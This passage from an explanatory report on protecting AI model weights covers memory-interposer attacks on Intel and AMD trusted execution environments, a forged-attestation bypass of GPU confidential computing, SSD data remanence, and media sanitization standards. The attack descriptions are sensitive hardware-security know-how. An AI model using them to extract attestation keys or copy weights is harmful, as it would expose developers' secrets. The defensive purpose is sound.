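Battering RAM changes the memory traffic. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). The attacker can then corrupt encrypted data or replay an old version of it. KU Leuven names data-center maintenance staff as one route to the necessary access and warns that the attack leaves no trace.

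WireTap passively observes encrypted memory traffic and uses repeated ciphertexts to recover the key used to prove that a program is running inside a genuine SGX enclave. A thief with that key can run the program outside an enclave and still convince customers that SGX is protecting it.

TEE.fail applies the same idea to DDR5. Earlier work had put the cost of a memory tap at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues used second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They extracted an Intel key from a machine that Intel's system still rated as fully up to date. AMD's Zen 5 processors hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor to prevent such attacks, but someone tapping the wires can still see it.

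The equipment could monitor only one memory channel, while TDX and SGX require enough modules to fill 16 channels. Chuang and colleagues therefore modified the operating system to put the data they wanted on the tapped channel. A technician who installed the same tap but did not control the software would see only part of the traffic. If a 1 TB model passed evenly through 16 channels, the tap would capture 62.5 GB of it, and only in encrypted form.

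Because the attack requires software access, who could carry it out depends on the hosting arrangement. At a provider that rents out accelerators, a technician and a system administrator could do it together. In a colocation cage, where the developer usually runs the software, a remote-hands technician would need an accomplice at the developer or a way to hack the server.

None of the three teams reported doing this secretly in a guarded data center, and there appears to be no public case of a criminal using these methods. The results show that the attacks are cheap and feasible, but not how often a technician could carry one out undetected.

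### Bypassing GPU protection with a stolen CPU key

Chuang and colleagues also defeated NVIDIA's confidential computing without reading any GPU memory. The customer relies on the processor's report to establish that the GPU is attached to a protected virtual machine, and the attack exploited that reliance.

The attacker first extracts an attestation key from one genuine Intel server and uses it to sign a false report about a protected virtual machine that doesn't exist. They then get a valid NVIDIA report from a GPU in another computer and present the two together. Software the researchers tested accepted the GPU report as if it belonged to the attacker's machine.

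If a developer's system relied on the same checks, it would release its weights to an ordinary server, where the attacker could copy them from unprotected memory. The GPU that produced the valid report might never handle the weights.

The tests used Dstack, a toolkit for running software in protected virtual machines, and two applications built on it, including a front end for a language model. Another developer's checks might be stricter, but a signature made with a stolen key looks the same as a legitimate one, so the customer needs further evidence about which machine it is dealing with.

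Stealing one attestation key can also do more harm than stealing one server's data. The attacker may be able to use the key far from the tapped server and long after removing the interposer, until someone discovers the theft and revokes the key.

### The chipmakers' response

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research applies to its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but maintains that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for the same reason.

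The companies made this exclusion before the attacks. Chuang and colleagues cite Intel and AMD documents from 2020 to 2022 that warned of incomplete protection against physical access. The companies expected servers to be in data centers whose operators would guard them.

The objection is that many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator. Relying on the operator for physical security requires much of the trust that the product was supposed to make unnecessary.

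Chuang and colleagues found the largest gap in blockchain networks that let anyone join with their own server. The owner of such a server can work on it at home for as long as they like. A technician in an AI data center has less time and may have an escort, so the manufacturers' assumption is more reasonable there.

Confidential computing can still keep out a curious administrator or a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor, provided that person has no physical access and the processor has no exploitable flaw. But developers shouldn't count on it as a full defense against hardware staff, especially if they rent the machines and rely on outside technicians to repair them.

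### New attacks in 2026

DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, actively interferes with DDR5 memory. DDR5's redesigned signals block the address tricks that Battering RAM used on DDR4, so De Meulemeester and colleagues made the memory discard selected writes instead. DDRop's parts cost $159 when bought for ten devices.

If a program changes a stored permission from "allowed" to "denied" and the interposer drops that write, the memory still contains "allowed", correctly encrypted. The processor can't tell that the data is old, because current designs don't check whether memory holds the latest version.

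Using this method on Intel TDX, the researchers switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form, and restored the original settings. This worked only in TDX's default mode. A stronger setting, cryptographic integrity, prevents this, but attackers can still forge the fingerprint of a virtual machine they launched themselves, so a customer could mistake that machine for a trusted one and send it secrets.

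Operators may find DDRop harder to notice than TEE.fail because DDRop runs at full speed, while TEE.fail had to slow the memory down. Both attacks need control of the host software as well as a visit to the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, contractors and system administrators among the people who might have that access.

Other recent attacks don't require physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can disrupt the setup of AMD's SEV-SNP, then read protected memory or forge attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes how to leak data from protected virtual machines through traces in AMD's processor cache. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using software to extract the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

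An attacker who already controls the host software might therefore prefer one of these to bribing a technician. Manufacturers can fix some software flaws with updates, but Intel told Chuang and colleagues that updates can't replace the memory encryption in existing processors. The interposer attacks could remain useful for as long as those processors are in service.

### Hardware fixes and proof of location

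New hardware could encrypt each write differently and check that memory is current. Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers waiting for such a fix unrealistic. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reports that AMD announced tamper-resistant chips in November 2026. However, those chips belong to AMD's Versal line, not its EPYC line of server processors.

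In the draft SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues ask accelerator makers for chips that control access to their own memory, even if the host is compromised, and that resist tampering wherever they handle unencrypted data. They note that Blackwell still depends on a protected processor for memory isolation and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Developers would have to negotiate for these features while the next chips are still being designed.

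For now, several companies offer ways to prove who manages a server. In Sakurai's system, an organization signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it owns, and a customer compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. This extra check takes about 5 milliseconds. Methods that use a separate security chip can take 550 milliseconds, but that delay is trivial if the check runs only when a model starts.

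AMD can issue a cloud company special attestation keys, which show that a report came from one of that company's machines. Intel has a similar system, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for SGX and TDX. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying a protected virtual machine to a known data center.

These checks can stop someone who extracts a key from their own server and pretends to be a cloud provider. They do much less against a dishonest technician inside the provider's building, because reports signed with a key extracted from an approved server carry an approved identifier. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's machines and leaves the organization responsible for guarding those machines.

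An approved list is still useful after a suspicious repair, since the operator can revoke the server's certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD to act, then issue a new one after an inspection. The inspection has to cover the attestation key as well as the hardware, because removing an interposer doesn't invalidate a stolen key.

### Checking a server after a repair

Besides an interposer, a visitor could leave behind a malicious expansion card. The card may be able to read or change the server's memory directly, because many cards do this in normal operation. Servers can restrict which memory each card can reach, but only if the operator has enabled the restriction and configured it correctly.

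Altered firmware on the management controller could give an attacker some of the software access that the interposer attacks need. A single visit to replace a memory module and a management module might then provide both the interposer and that access. The combination appears untested, but it is a good reason to check the whole server after a repair, not just the part named on the ticket.

No single check covers every kind of tampering:

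| Check | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the memory sockets and expansion slots | An interposer or an extra card | Altered firmware, or a tap built into a normal-looking module |
| Comparison of part and serial numbers with the repair ticket | An unexpected card or a swapped part | A passive tap, which has no serial number for the server to read |
| Memory speed and error tests | A tap that slows the memory or causes faults | DDRop at full speed, or a tap that is inactive during the test |
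| Comparison of firmware with approved versions | Altered startup code or management firmware | Firmware outside the check, or a report that malicious code has falsified |
| Remote attestation | Unapproved software at startup | Interposers and forged reports |

In firmware attestation, each piece of startup code records the next piece's fingerprint in a security chip before that piece runs. Another computer then compares the signed list of fingerprints with those of the versions the operator approved. This should detect ordinary malicious firmware installed by a technician, but only if the first piece of code and the security chip are sound. Signature checks can also fail. In 2025, Google found a weakness that allowed malicious low-level code to load on AMD processors, according to Unmitigated Risk's timeline.

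New memory modules also need testing before installation. In the 2024 attack BadRAM, researchers altered the small chip from which a server reads a memory module's specifications. The equipment cost less than $10, and the attack let them fake AMD attestation reports, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes that check memory at startup, but the later Battering RAM attack got around them by staying inactive until the checks had finished.

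After a memory repair, someone who didn't do the work should compare the sockets with photographs taken before the repair. A separate trusted computer should then check the firmware, and the server should get access to weights and keys only after passing both checks.

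## Why can an erased solid-state drive still hold data?

Unlike working memory, an SSD keeps its data without power, so someone who takes one from a server has plenty of time to read it. Operators therefore try to erase drives before the drives leave the building. But deleting or overwriting a file on an SSD often leaves the old version in the flash chips, where the server can't reach it. Erasing the whole drive is more reliable, but it depends on the drive's own software and only works if the drive still accepts commands.

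### How an old copy survives

Flash memory stores data in pages, typically 16 KB each in current chips (Buddhanoy, Milenkovic and colleagues, *Page-Overwrite Data Sanitization in 3D NAND Flash*, 2025). A drive can write a single page but can erase only a whole block of hundreds of pages. Writing only turns 1s into 0s, and erasing turns every bit back into a 1, so the drive normally can't reuse a page until it has erased the block.

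Erasing a block to change one page would be slow and wear out the flash, so the drive writes the new version to an empty page. The flash translation layer, software on the drive's controller chip, maps the logical addresses that the server uses to the physical pages that hold the data.

Suppose a drive has two blocks, A and B, with four pages each. A server stores a password file at logical address 7 and later tries to destroy it by overwriting it with zeros:

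| Step | Server | Drive | Old password |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves the password at address 7 | Writes it to page A1 and maps address 7 to A1 | In A1 |
| 2 | Overwrites address 7 with zeros | Writes the zeros to A2 and maps address 7 to A2 | Still in A1 |
| 3 | Reads address 7 to check | Returns the zeros from A2 | Still in A1 |
| 4 | Saves two other files | Fills A3 and A4 | Still in A1 |
| 5 | Nothing | Copies A2, A3 and A4 to block B, then erases block A | Gone |

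After step 2, no logical address leads to A1, but someone who reads the flash chip directly can still find the password. Drives postpone step 5, called garbage collection, to save time and reduce wear, and it never happens if a technician removes the drive first.

Garbage collection also creates extra copies, because it copies current data to a new block and may not erase the original immediately. In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, Wei, Grupp and colleagues (2011) saved 1,000 small files on an SSD and found up to 16 old copies of some of them.

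### Spare space and the TRIM command

SSDs contain more flash than their advertised capacity, which gives the controller room to move data around. The drives that Wei and colleagues tested had 6–25% extra. At that ratio, a 3.84 TB cache drive would have 230 to 960 GB that the server can't address. Drives also retire worn-out blocks, which may still contain data. Geldman and Hatfield, of the drive makers Kioxia and Seagate, note that the drive's normal interface can't access the extra capacity or the retired storage, so an auditor can't use that interface to check them.

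Deleting a file usually just removes it from the operating system's index. The operating system can then send a command called TRIM, which marks the file's addresses as unused so that the drive can erase the data there during garbage collection. Afonin (2025) stresses in *What TRIM, DRAT, and DZAT Really Mean for SSD Forensics* that the operating system, not the SSD, decides when to send TRIM.

Studies disagree about how much data survives TRIM. *Empirical analysis of solid state disk data retention* (2011) tested 16 drives and could recover nearly everything without TRIM, but at most 27% of blocks with it. *SSD Forensic* (2023) concludes that recovery is almost impossible with TRIM on. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) argues that the original data very likely remains in at least one block, because manufacturers limit how often the drive erases blocks.

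The last two claims may both be right, because after TRIM many drives return zeros for a deleted address even if they haven't erased the page yet. An investigator may find the whole file by reading the chips directly, even when a normal read of the drive finds nothing. *Can You Recover Data After TRIM?*, from the data-recovery company Rossmann Group, lists power loss and controller failure among the reasons the erasure may never happen, so a file deleted shortly before a drive breaks may still be intact.

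### The 2011 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested 12 drives, including several USB devices. They filled each drive with a recognizable pattern, tried to erase it, took the drive apart and read the flash chips with a custom circuit board. The board cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost as little as $200 and need only moderate skill.

| Method | What they found |
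|---|---|
| Built-in erase command | Worked reliably on 4 of the 7 drives they could check |
| Overwriting the whole drive | Two passes were usually enough, but one drive kept about 1% of its data (1 GB) after 20 |
| Overwriting one file | 0.01% to 75.7% of the file remained on SSDs |
| Overwriting free space 100 times | 79–87% of the deleted data remained on one SSD |
| Degaussing (applying a strong magnetic field) | All data remained on all 7 chips tested, because flash isn't magnetic |

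Only eight of the 12 drives supported the built-in erase command, and one of those encrypted its data, so the researchers couldn't verify the result. The command failed on three others. Two of them returned an error unless their firmware had recently restarted. The third returned a success message with all its data intact, so a technician who followed the correct procedure would have had no reason to keep that drive in the building.

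The paper's text gives the share of data remaining on SSDs after single-file erasure as 4–75%, but its table includes values as low as 0.01%. Even that could matter for small secrets. The test files were 1 GB each, so 0.01% is 100 KB, enough space for more than 3,000 encryption keys of 256 bits.

### Evidence on newer drives

These results are 15 years old, and none of the drives used NVMe, the interface most data-center SSDs use today. No published test appears to have read the chips of current NVMe drives after an erase. A mailing-list post, *Data remanence on solid state storage*, expresses hope that someone will repeat the 2011 work on 2025 hardware. Micron, which makes SSDs, hired the data-recovery company Kroll Ontrack to validate the erase function on its 1100 model, but that drive is for personal computers and uses the older SATA interface.

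Research on newer chips suggests that erasing a single file is still difficult. Wei and colleagues had proposed overwriting old pages in place by turning all their remaining 1s into 0s. Buddhanoy and colleagues tried this on chips that stack cells in 64 layers, and it removed the target data but damaged neighboring pages. In chips that store three bits per cell, the median error rate in those pages rose to about 5% or 13%, depending on the type of cell, which is too high for normal error correction to fix. The researchers' gentler method kept errors below 0.8% but guaranteed the removal of only about 90% of the old data.

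Data may also be recoverable after it is overwritten in place. *Data Recovery from “Scrubbed” NAND Flash Storage* (Hasan and Ray, 2020) describes partial or complete recovery from such pages, which is possible because a cell's exact voltage can retain traces of its earlier contents. Laboratory researchers have also recovered some data after a normal block erase. Such recovery would probably require far more skill than reading an unerased chip, so it is mainly a concern for developers trying to keep out governments.

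NVMe drives offer a better way to check an erase. Erasing blocks or changing the encryption key can invalidate a drive's error-correction codes, so later reads fail. *Storage Sanitization Recent Evolution* (Suhler, 2024) describes a new feature that returns the data despite these errors. In a later talk, Suhler (2025) says verification still can't check flash that the drive has marked as unused. Customers may also worry about faulty firmware, a faulty erase tool or a technician's mistake, and Suhler notes that some may prefer to destroy the drive.

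### Erasing the key instead of the data

A self-encrypting drive encrypts all data before writing it to the flash, even if the owner never sets a password. Destroying the drive's encryption key makes all the data unreadable at once. This is called cryptographic erase, and it took less than a second on one drive in the 2011 tests. It also covers old copies, spare space and retired blocks, which overwriting can miss. Huffman and Prewitt (2024) recommend encryption because a server can't address the hidden pages.

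However, cryptographic erase is hard to verify, because the flash contains the same meaningless data whether the drive has destroyed the key or still stores it. Wei and colleagues suggested deleting the key and then erasing every block, so that a laboratory could at least confirm that the blocks were erased.

Deleting the key also protects only data that was encrypted with it. This is a problem for software encryption, which an owner might use on the boot drives of NVIDIA's DGX B300 server. If the owner turns it on after months of use, the software writes encrypted versions of the files to new pages, but the old versions can remain readable until garbage collection erases them. The owner should therefore turn on encryption before storing anything sensitive.

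Drives may soon need more encryption keys. Chandramouli, Suhler and colleagues (2026) report in *The Storage Security Shake-Up* that the 2025 version of a common encryption standard recommends using one key for at most 1 TiB (about 1.1 TB) of data and sets a firm limit of 256 TiB. Earlier versions set almost no limit. A 3.84 TB drive with one key would meet the requirement but not the recommendation. If a drive has several keys, a cryptographic erase has to destroy all of them.

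### Flaws in self-encrypting drives

In *Self-encrypting deception*, Meijer and van Gastel examined the firmware of nine SSD models from three manufacturers. They published their findings in 2018 and 2019. They considered a thief who has a locked drive but not its password.

| Verdict | Models |
|---|---|
| Compromised | Crucial MX100, MX200 and MX300; Samsung T3 and T5 |
| Probably compromised | Sandisk X600 |
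| Depends on the settings | Samsung 840 EVO and 850 EVO |
| Probably safe | Samsung 950 PRO |

Several models checked the password but didn't need it to decrypt the key, so anyone who could alter the firmware to skip the check could read all the data. The MX300 used the password to protect the key, but it also stored copies of a master key protected by a blank password. Meijer and van Gastel blamed complicated standards that didn't explain how to manage the keys and compliance tests that checked only whether drives responded correctly to commands.

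The Samsung 840 EVO had a flaw caused by the way flash works. When an owner set a password, the drive saved a protected version of its key, but about one time in 20 it wrote it to a different place and left the unprotected version behind. Ordinary office use overwrote the old copy within about a week, but the copy would remain if someone removed the drive sooner.

Most of these flaws affect locking more than erasing. Meijer and van Gastel reported no model that failed to create a new random key during an erase. But a drive that creates a new key may still hold a copy of the old one, as the 840 EVO shows.

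BitLocker made the problem worse because, by default, it did not use its own encryption on drives that had built-in encryption. Microsoft changed this default after the findings became public. In responses collected by the security coordination center CERT/CC, Samsung recommended firmware updates for its portable drives, while Seagate said that its certified self-encrypting drives were already protected against these attacks.

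The 950 PRO, the only internal NVMe drive in the study, did best, but one consumer model from 2015 is weak evidence about current data-center drives. There appears to be no comparable public study of those. Meijer and van Gastel recommended using software encryption as well, which still makes sense for model weights because a thief would then have to defeat both the drive's encryption and the software's.

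### The L.O.C.K. design

Google, Microsoft and several SSD manufacturers have designed a system called L.O.C.K. to make cryptographic erase more trustworthy. CHIPS Alliance (2025), which hosts the specification, says cloud providers currently destroy drives by default because they don't consider the drives' own erase functions reliable enough. L.O.C.K. is meant to protect against attackers as capable as governments, including those who steal a drive, take it apart and run their own firmware on it.

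L.O.C.K. puts key management in a separate security block within the drive. The main firmware can ask this block to load a key but can never read the key itself, so a firmware bug like those in the 2018 study should no longer expose it. The block needs several secrets to unlock the data:

- A secret in the drive's fuses, which are tiny components that the drive can permanently alter.
- A second secret in rewritable storage such as flash.
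- A key that the data's owner controls.
- Optional access keys from outside the drive, for example from a remote key server.

Destroying either of the first two secrets erases the whole drive. The fuses are the safer choice because the drive blows every bit in place and leaves no old copy elsewhere. Each drive has room for 4 to 16 fuse secrets, used one at a time, so an owner can erase it this way only a limited number of times. After that, the drive can keep working, but it has no fuse secret left to destroy.

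The drive can also report whether it has destroyed its secrets, which Microsoft calls "attested secure erase". An operator could compare these reports with its list of retired drives. But the main firmware still has to start each erase and carry out the steps in the right order. CHIPS Alliance expects an independent review of each product, since manufacturers may implement a sound specification incorrectly.

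Google and Microsoft have committed to using L.O.C.K. in their storage products. The outside keys have their own standard, the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Storage Feature Set* (2026), published in April. The keys are optional so that L.O.C.K. can work with older systems, but an AI developer should probably insist on them because they help with the hardest case, a drive that no longer responds.

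### Drives too broken to erase

A drive's controller can fail while its flash chips still work. The technician then can't send an erase command, but someone else may be able to remove the chips and read them. Earlier estimates from Meta's training runs imply roughly 120 to 400 SSD faults a year in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. Some of those drives will still accept commands, but others may not. A drive stuck in read-only mode, like some in Meta's later job, may also fail to carry out an erase command.

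What a thief can recover depends mostly on decisions the owner made before the failure:

| Protection before the failure | What a thief could read | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Potentially everything on the working chips | Destroy the chips |
| Self-encrypting, with no password set | Everything, if the thief can get the controller working again | Destroy the chips and the controller |
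| Self-encrypting, with a password | Nothing, unless the drive has a flaw | Destroy the drive in case it has one |
| Software encryption, with the key elsewhere | Only encrypted data | Delete the key |
| L.O.C.K. with an outside access key | Only encrypted data, if the design works as intended | Delete the outside key |

Reading the chips of an unencrypted drive has probably become harder since 2011, because modern controllers scramble data in ways a thief has to reverse. Built-in encryption is a much bigger obstacle. For SandForce, an older family of controllers, Rossmann Group says there is no publicly documented way to extract the key from a dead controller, so reading the chips yields only encrypted data.

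A drive that seems dead may have only a minor fault, such as a failed power component. If a thief replaces that component, a self-encrypting drive with no password set will decrypt its contents as usual. The operator shouldn't assume a drive is safe just because its own technicians couldn't start it.

Keeping part of the key outside the drive avoids this problem. Huffman and Prewitt recommend protecting all of a drive's keys with a secret that isn't stored on the drive. The owner can then delete that secret even if the drive is broken. This also protects a working drive if someone steals it before the operator erases it.

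### Encryption compared with destruction

If a dead drive isn't encrypted, the main option is to physically destroy it. SNIA, a storage industry association, says this may be the only way to make sure nobody can recover the data. Another advantage is that a witness can watch the destruction. But the data is unprotected until the drive is destroyed, and the drive may spend days on a shelf or in a truck first.

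The shredder also has to cut finely enough to break every chip. Each flash chip holds part of the data and can still work outside the drive. If a shredder produces pieces 20 mm across and a packaged chip measures 12 by 18 mm, some chips could come out whole. A thief could then read them much as Wei and colleagues did. Recyclers already reuse old chips. *In Search of Lost Data* (Schneider, Lautner and colleagues, 2025) found earlier users' data on 75 of 614 USB drives sold as new.

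Breaking a chip's plastic package may leave the silicon inside intact, so the pieces should be smaller than the silicon itself. Even then, if a chip stores 128 GB on 64 mm² of silicon, a fragment 2 mm square contains the memory cells for 8 GB. Reading them would be very difficult because the shredder would have cut the circuits that connect them, but there is little public evidence about whether a well-equipped laboratory could do it. SNIA warns that a 2 mm piece of magnetic disk can hold large amounts of recoverable data, and it now lists only melting and incineration as approved methods of destruction.

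Encrypting drives from first use costs much less than destroying working ones, and it protects data during storage and transport. Its main weakness is that a setup mistake can go unnoticed for years. For drives that will hold unreleased weights or user records, a developer should probably use software encryption from the start and keep the keys on another system. The developer can then reuse drives that pass a full erase and destroy any that are broken or that ever held sensitive data unencrypted.

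## What do sanitization standards require?

How thoroughly an operator needs to erase a part depends on who might try to read it afterward. Sanitization standards offer three methods: clear, purge and destroy. The table follows the July 2025 draft of NIST's main sanitization guideline, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025).

| Method | Attacker it should defeat | Typical techniques for an SSD | Reuse afterward |
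|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Someone who connects the drive to a computer and reads it normally | Overwriting every address the server can reach | Yes |
| Purge | A laboratory with the most advanced equipment | Built-in commands that erase every block or destroy the encryption key | Usually |
| Destroy | The same laboratory | Disintegration, melting or incineration | No |

Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that a government could have such a laboratory. *Storage Sanitization* (Suhler, 2023) describes purge as protecting data even if someone takes the device apart and reads its storage directly. By definition, then, a successful purge protects data as well as destruction does. In practice, the two differ in whether anyone can reuse the drive and how the owner can tell that the method worked.

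### Revision 2 of SP 800-88

Chandramouli and Hibbard published the final version of SP 800-88 Revision 2 on 26 September 2025. It replaced Revision 1, from December 2014, which had instructions for each type of device.

Revision 2 of SP 800-88 focuses more on management. According to NIST's announcement of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, an organization should run a sanitization program covering all its storage, with trained staff, records, and a policy that matches each category of data to a method. For techniques, the organization should follow IEEE 2883 (a standard from the engineering association IEEE), specifications from the US National Security Agency (NSA), or another standard it has approved. SP 800-88 now gives detailed guidance only on cryptographic erase.

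This should keep the guideline from going out of date as drives change. But a small operator can no longer look up the right technique for each device in a free NIST document, because IEEE normally charges for its standards. Contracts that demand several rounds of overwriting are out of date. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft advises against this practice, which could involve up to 39 passes, because it adds very little protection.

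SP 800-88 is voluntary for private companies, and its categories suit government data better than model weights. According to the draft, unclassified media need no sanitization if they have never been in a classified system and hold no personal information or data marked "For Official Use Only". Read literally, this would exempt a drive that holds only a company's weights. But elsewhere the draft allows disposal without sanitization only if disclosing the data would cause no harm, financial or otherwise. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by putting unreleased weights in its own highest category.

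The category then largely determines the method. Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for the erasure-software company Blancco, explains the final text's recommendations. An organization should purge drives rather than clear them whenever possible, and it can purge drives of any sensitivity that it will reuse internally. If drives will leave the organization, purging may also be enough for those of low or moderate sensitivity, but the organization should destroy highly sensitive ones first.

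### Conditions for cryptographic erase

Under the July 2025 draft, an organization should rely on cryptographic erase only if:

- The drive encrypted all the sensitive data before storing it. If someone turned encryption on later, or nobody knows when it started, the organization should use another method.
- The owner can erase every copy of the key, or of a second key that protects it.
- The owner knows which commands do this.
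- The encryption module has passed validation under FIPS 140, a US government standard.

The final text also asks for at least 128-bit security and a detailed record of each erase, according to BitRaser, another seller of erasure software. Connolly says the text warns against relying on cryptographic erase for data that will stay sensitive for a long time, because future computers, including quantum computers, might break the encryption. This is probably a bigger concern for users' conversations than for weights, because a model may be obsolete in a few years, while a medical question could embarrass the person who asked it for decades.

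When encryption keys are stored outside the drive, an owner can make a broken drive unreadable by destroying the keys, but Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that backup copies of the keys could later be used to decrypt the data. The final text clarifies when externally managed keys may be acceptable, and BitRaser's summary still lists copies held elsewhere as a reason for caution.

Suppose a key server backs up its keys every night and keeps each backup for 90 days. If the operator deletes a drive's key today, someone with access to the backups could still decrypt the drive for nearly three months. The operator should either destroy the drive or keep it locked up until the last backup containing its key expires.

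The draft also lists ten things to ask a drive's maker before relying on cryptographic erase, with sample answers for an imaginary drive. If that drive detects a defect where it stores a key, it tries to rewrite the location and can still report success. It also stores its logs unencrypted and keeps them after the erase. A buyer would not learn either fact by asking only whether the drive supports cryptographic erase.

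### Checking and recording the result

Verification means checking how the work on one item went. After an erase, the operator checks whether the tool finished, whether it reported errors and whether the drive is healthy. After destruction, someone inspects the remains.

Validation means deciding whether the method removed the data. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a shredder that works normally but leaves pieces 50% larger than the organization allows. Verification would show that the shredder finished, but the organization should still reject the result. It should also reject an SSD that someone tried to erase with a magnet.

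Revision 2 doesn't require anyone to read the drive after a clear or purge unless the organization has its own rule requiring it. This seems too lenient for an AI developer. In the 2011 experiment by Wei and colleagues, one drive reported a successful erase although all its data was intact, so checking only the completion message would have missed the failure.

IEEE 2883 is stricter, according to Jetico's *IEEE 2883-2022 Standard for Sanitizing Storage Explained*. The operator should read random locations covering at least 5% of the addressable space after a clear, and the entire space after a purge, although a full read may not be possible after a cryptographic erase.

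Reading an entire 3.84 TB drive would take about 13 minutes at an assumed 5 GB a second, and software could check many drives at once. The operator could also write a recognizable pattern before a cryptographic erase and check afterward that the drive no longer returns it. Neither test covers the spare flash that a server can't address, but either would probably have shown that the drive in the 2011 experiment still held data.

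The draft asks for a certificate for each item, which can be electronic. It should include:

- The manufacturer, model, serial number and type of storage.
- The method, technique and software version.
- How someone verified the result.
- The destination of the item, if known.
- The name, position, contact details and signature of whoever verified and validated the work, with the date and place.

An organization can't detect a stolen drive from these certificates unless it also records drives when they arrive and when they leave their last server. Otherwise, as Chandramouli and Hibbard point out, the records show only that some items were sanitized, not that all were. A developer worried about insiders should also have a second person verify the sanitization, since a technician who wants to keep a drive could sign a false certificate for it.

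### IEEE, ISO and NSA rules

IEEE published standard 2883 in 2022 because some earlier standards had no mandatory requirements. Suhler (2023), in *IEEE Security in Storage Working Group*, argues that claiming compliance with such a standard is meaningless. Chandramouli and colleagues report that specifications for NVMe drives, including one for data-center SSDs, now refer to IEEE 2883 for purging. A developer can therefore require compliance with IEEE 2883 when it buys drives.

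A companion document, IEEE 2883.1, helps organizations choose a sanitization method. It came out in June 2025, according to mystandards.biz's *Standard IEEE 2883.1-2025* (2025). BitRaser says it treats the choice as a matter of governance as well as technology, because organizations face different risks and laws.

Developers that rent cloud storage can't reach the physical drives, so cryptographic erase may be the only practical way to purge their data, according to Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft. If each customer's data has its own key, the provider can erase one customer's data without affecting other customers' data on the same drive. However, according to the draft, erasing the whole device is still preferable because data may have spilled into other areas. IEEE is preparing separate recommendations for cloud storage.

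Two broader standards make sanitization part of an organization's general security. Control MP-6 in NIST's SP 800-53, reproduced in *MP-6 Media Sanitization*, requires organizations to sanitize the media they specify before disposal, reuse or release from their control. It covers network components and storage that is hard to remove.

The international standard ISO/IEC 27040, updated in January 2024, contains requirements for storage security. Companies certified under the general security standard ISO/IEC 27001 are likely to encounter it, because the guidance accompanying 27001 refers to it. Chandramouli and colleagues report that auditors now explicitly check storage.

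The strictest rules apply to classified data. STIG Viewer's *Classified Material Destruction* (2025), a US defense checklist, says that overwriting can't declassify a hard drive. A drive that has only been cleared must stay in its original classified environment.

For solid-state storage, NSA's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014) allows incineration, or disintegration in an NSA-evaluated machine into particles with a nominal edge length of 2 mm. It strongly recommends disintegrating these devices in bulk with others, which presumably makes the fragments harder to match. The manual's definition of solid-state storage covers working memory and programmable chips as well as drives. A developer that follows the NSA rules should take the particle size from the newer edition, NSA's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2026), which came out in February.

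Cutting a flash chip in a 12 by 18 mm package into 2 mm pieces would produce about 54 of them, while a coarse shredder could leave the chip whole. Revision 2 advises against shredding or pulverizing anything above the lowest sensitivity. IEEE 2883 still allows disintegration, which SNIA's chart of that standard lists alongside incineration and melting. A developer who pays for "shredding" should therefore ask how small the pieces will be.

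### Applying the rules to four parts

In this example, the two SSDs held unreleased weights, which the developer puts in its highest category.

| Part | Where data may remain | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Working encrypted SSD, for reuse in the same company | Its flash chips | Purge it by destroying the key and then erasing every block |
| Dead SSD | Its flash chips | Delete any key stored elsewhere, then destroy the drive |
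| Accelerator board, for return under warranty | Small chips for firmware, settings and logs | Find out what the chips can hold, erase them if possible, or keep the board |
| Network switch with stored settings | Flash chips or an internal drive | Reset it, change its passwords and keys, and destroy the storage if the settings are highly sensitive |

The working SSD needs a purge even though it stays in the company. If it moves from a training cluster to an office server, people who may not have permission to see the weights will have access to it. If the company wanted to sell the drive, Revision 2 would call for destroying it instead, however well the purge worked.

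A dead SSD can't carry out an erase command, so destruction may be the only method left. If the drive's software encryption key was stored on another system, deleting every copy of the key protects the data until the drive is disintegrated. Deleting the key might count as a purge if the drive met all the conditions for one. But the developer would be relying on setup records from years earlier, and it loses little by destroying a drive that no longer works.

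The rules for the accelerator board depend on whether it stays under the owner's control. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft treats a part as still under the owner's control if an outside engineer repairs it on site under supervision, or if a maintenance company takes it away under a contract that protects its data. A part exchanged under warranty is outside the owner's control because it won't come back.

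HBM loses its contents without power, but other chips on the board may not. The developer can ask the manufacturer for a statement of volatility, a document that identifies the memory in a product and whether it keeps data without power. A simplified, invented example might look like this:

| Memory | Keeps data without power | Owner's software can write to it | How to erase it |
|---|---|---|---|
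| HBM | No | Yes | Disconnect the power |
| Firmware chip | Yes | Only through signed updates | Reinstall the firmware |
| Settings and error log | Yes | Partly | Use the maker's reset command |

The third column is the most useful for this decision. If the owner's software can't put anything sensitive on a chip, there is little to erase. But if an administrator can write freely to the chip, even a tiny one could hold a stolen encryption key, which would leave the building when the hardware is legitimately returned. The draft warns that manufacturers describe volatility in different ways, so a developer should compare their statements carefully. It should also ask for the statements before buying, while it can still choose another product.

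If the developer can't rule out highly sensitive data on the board, Revision 2 points to destruction. A site that returned five accelerators a day, each worth $20,000, would lose $36.5 million a year by destroying them instead. The developer therefore has a strong financial reason to get a clear answer from the manufacturer.

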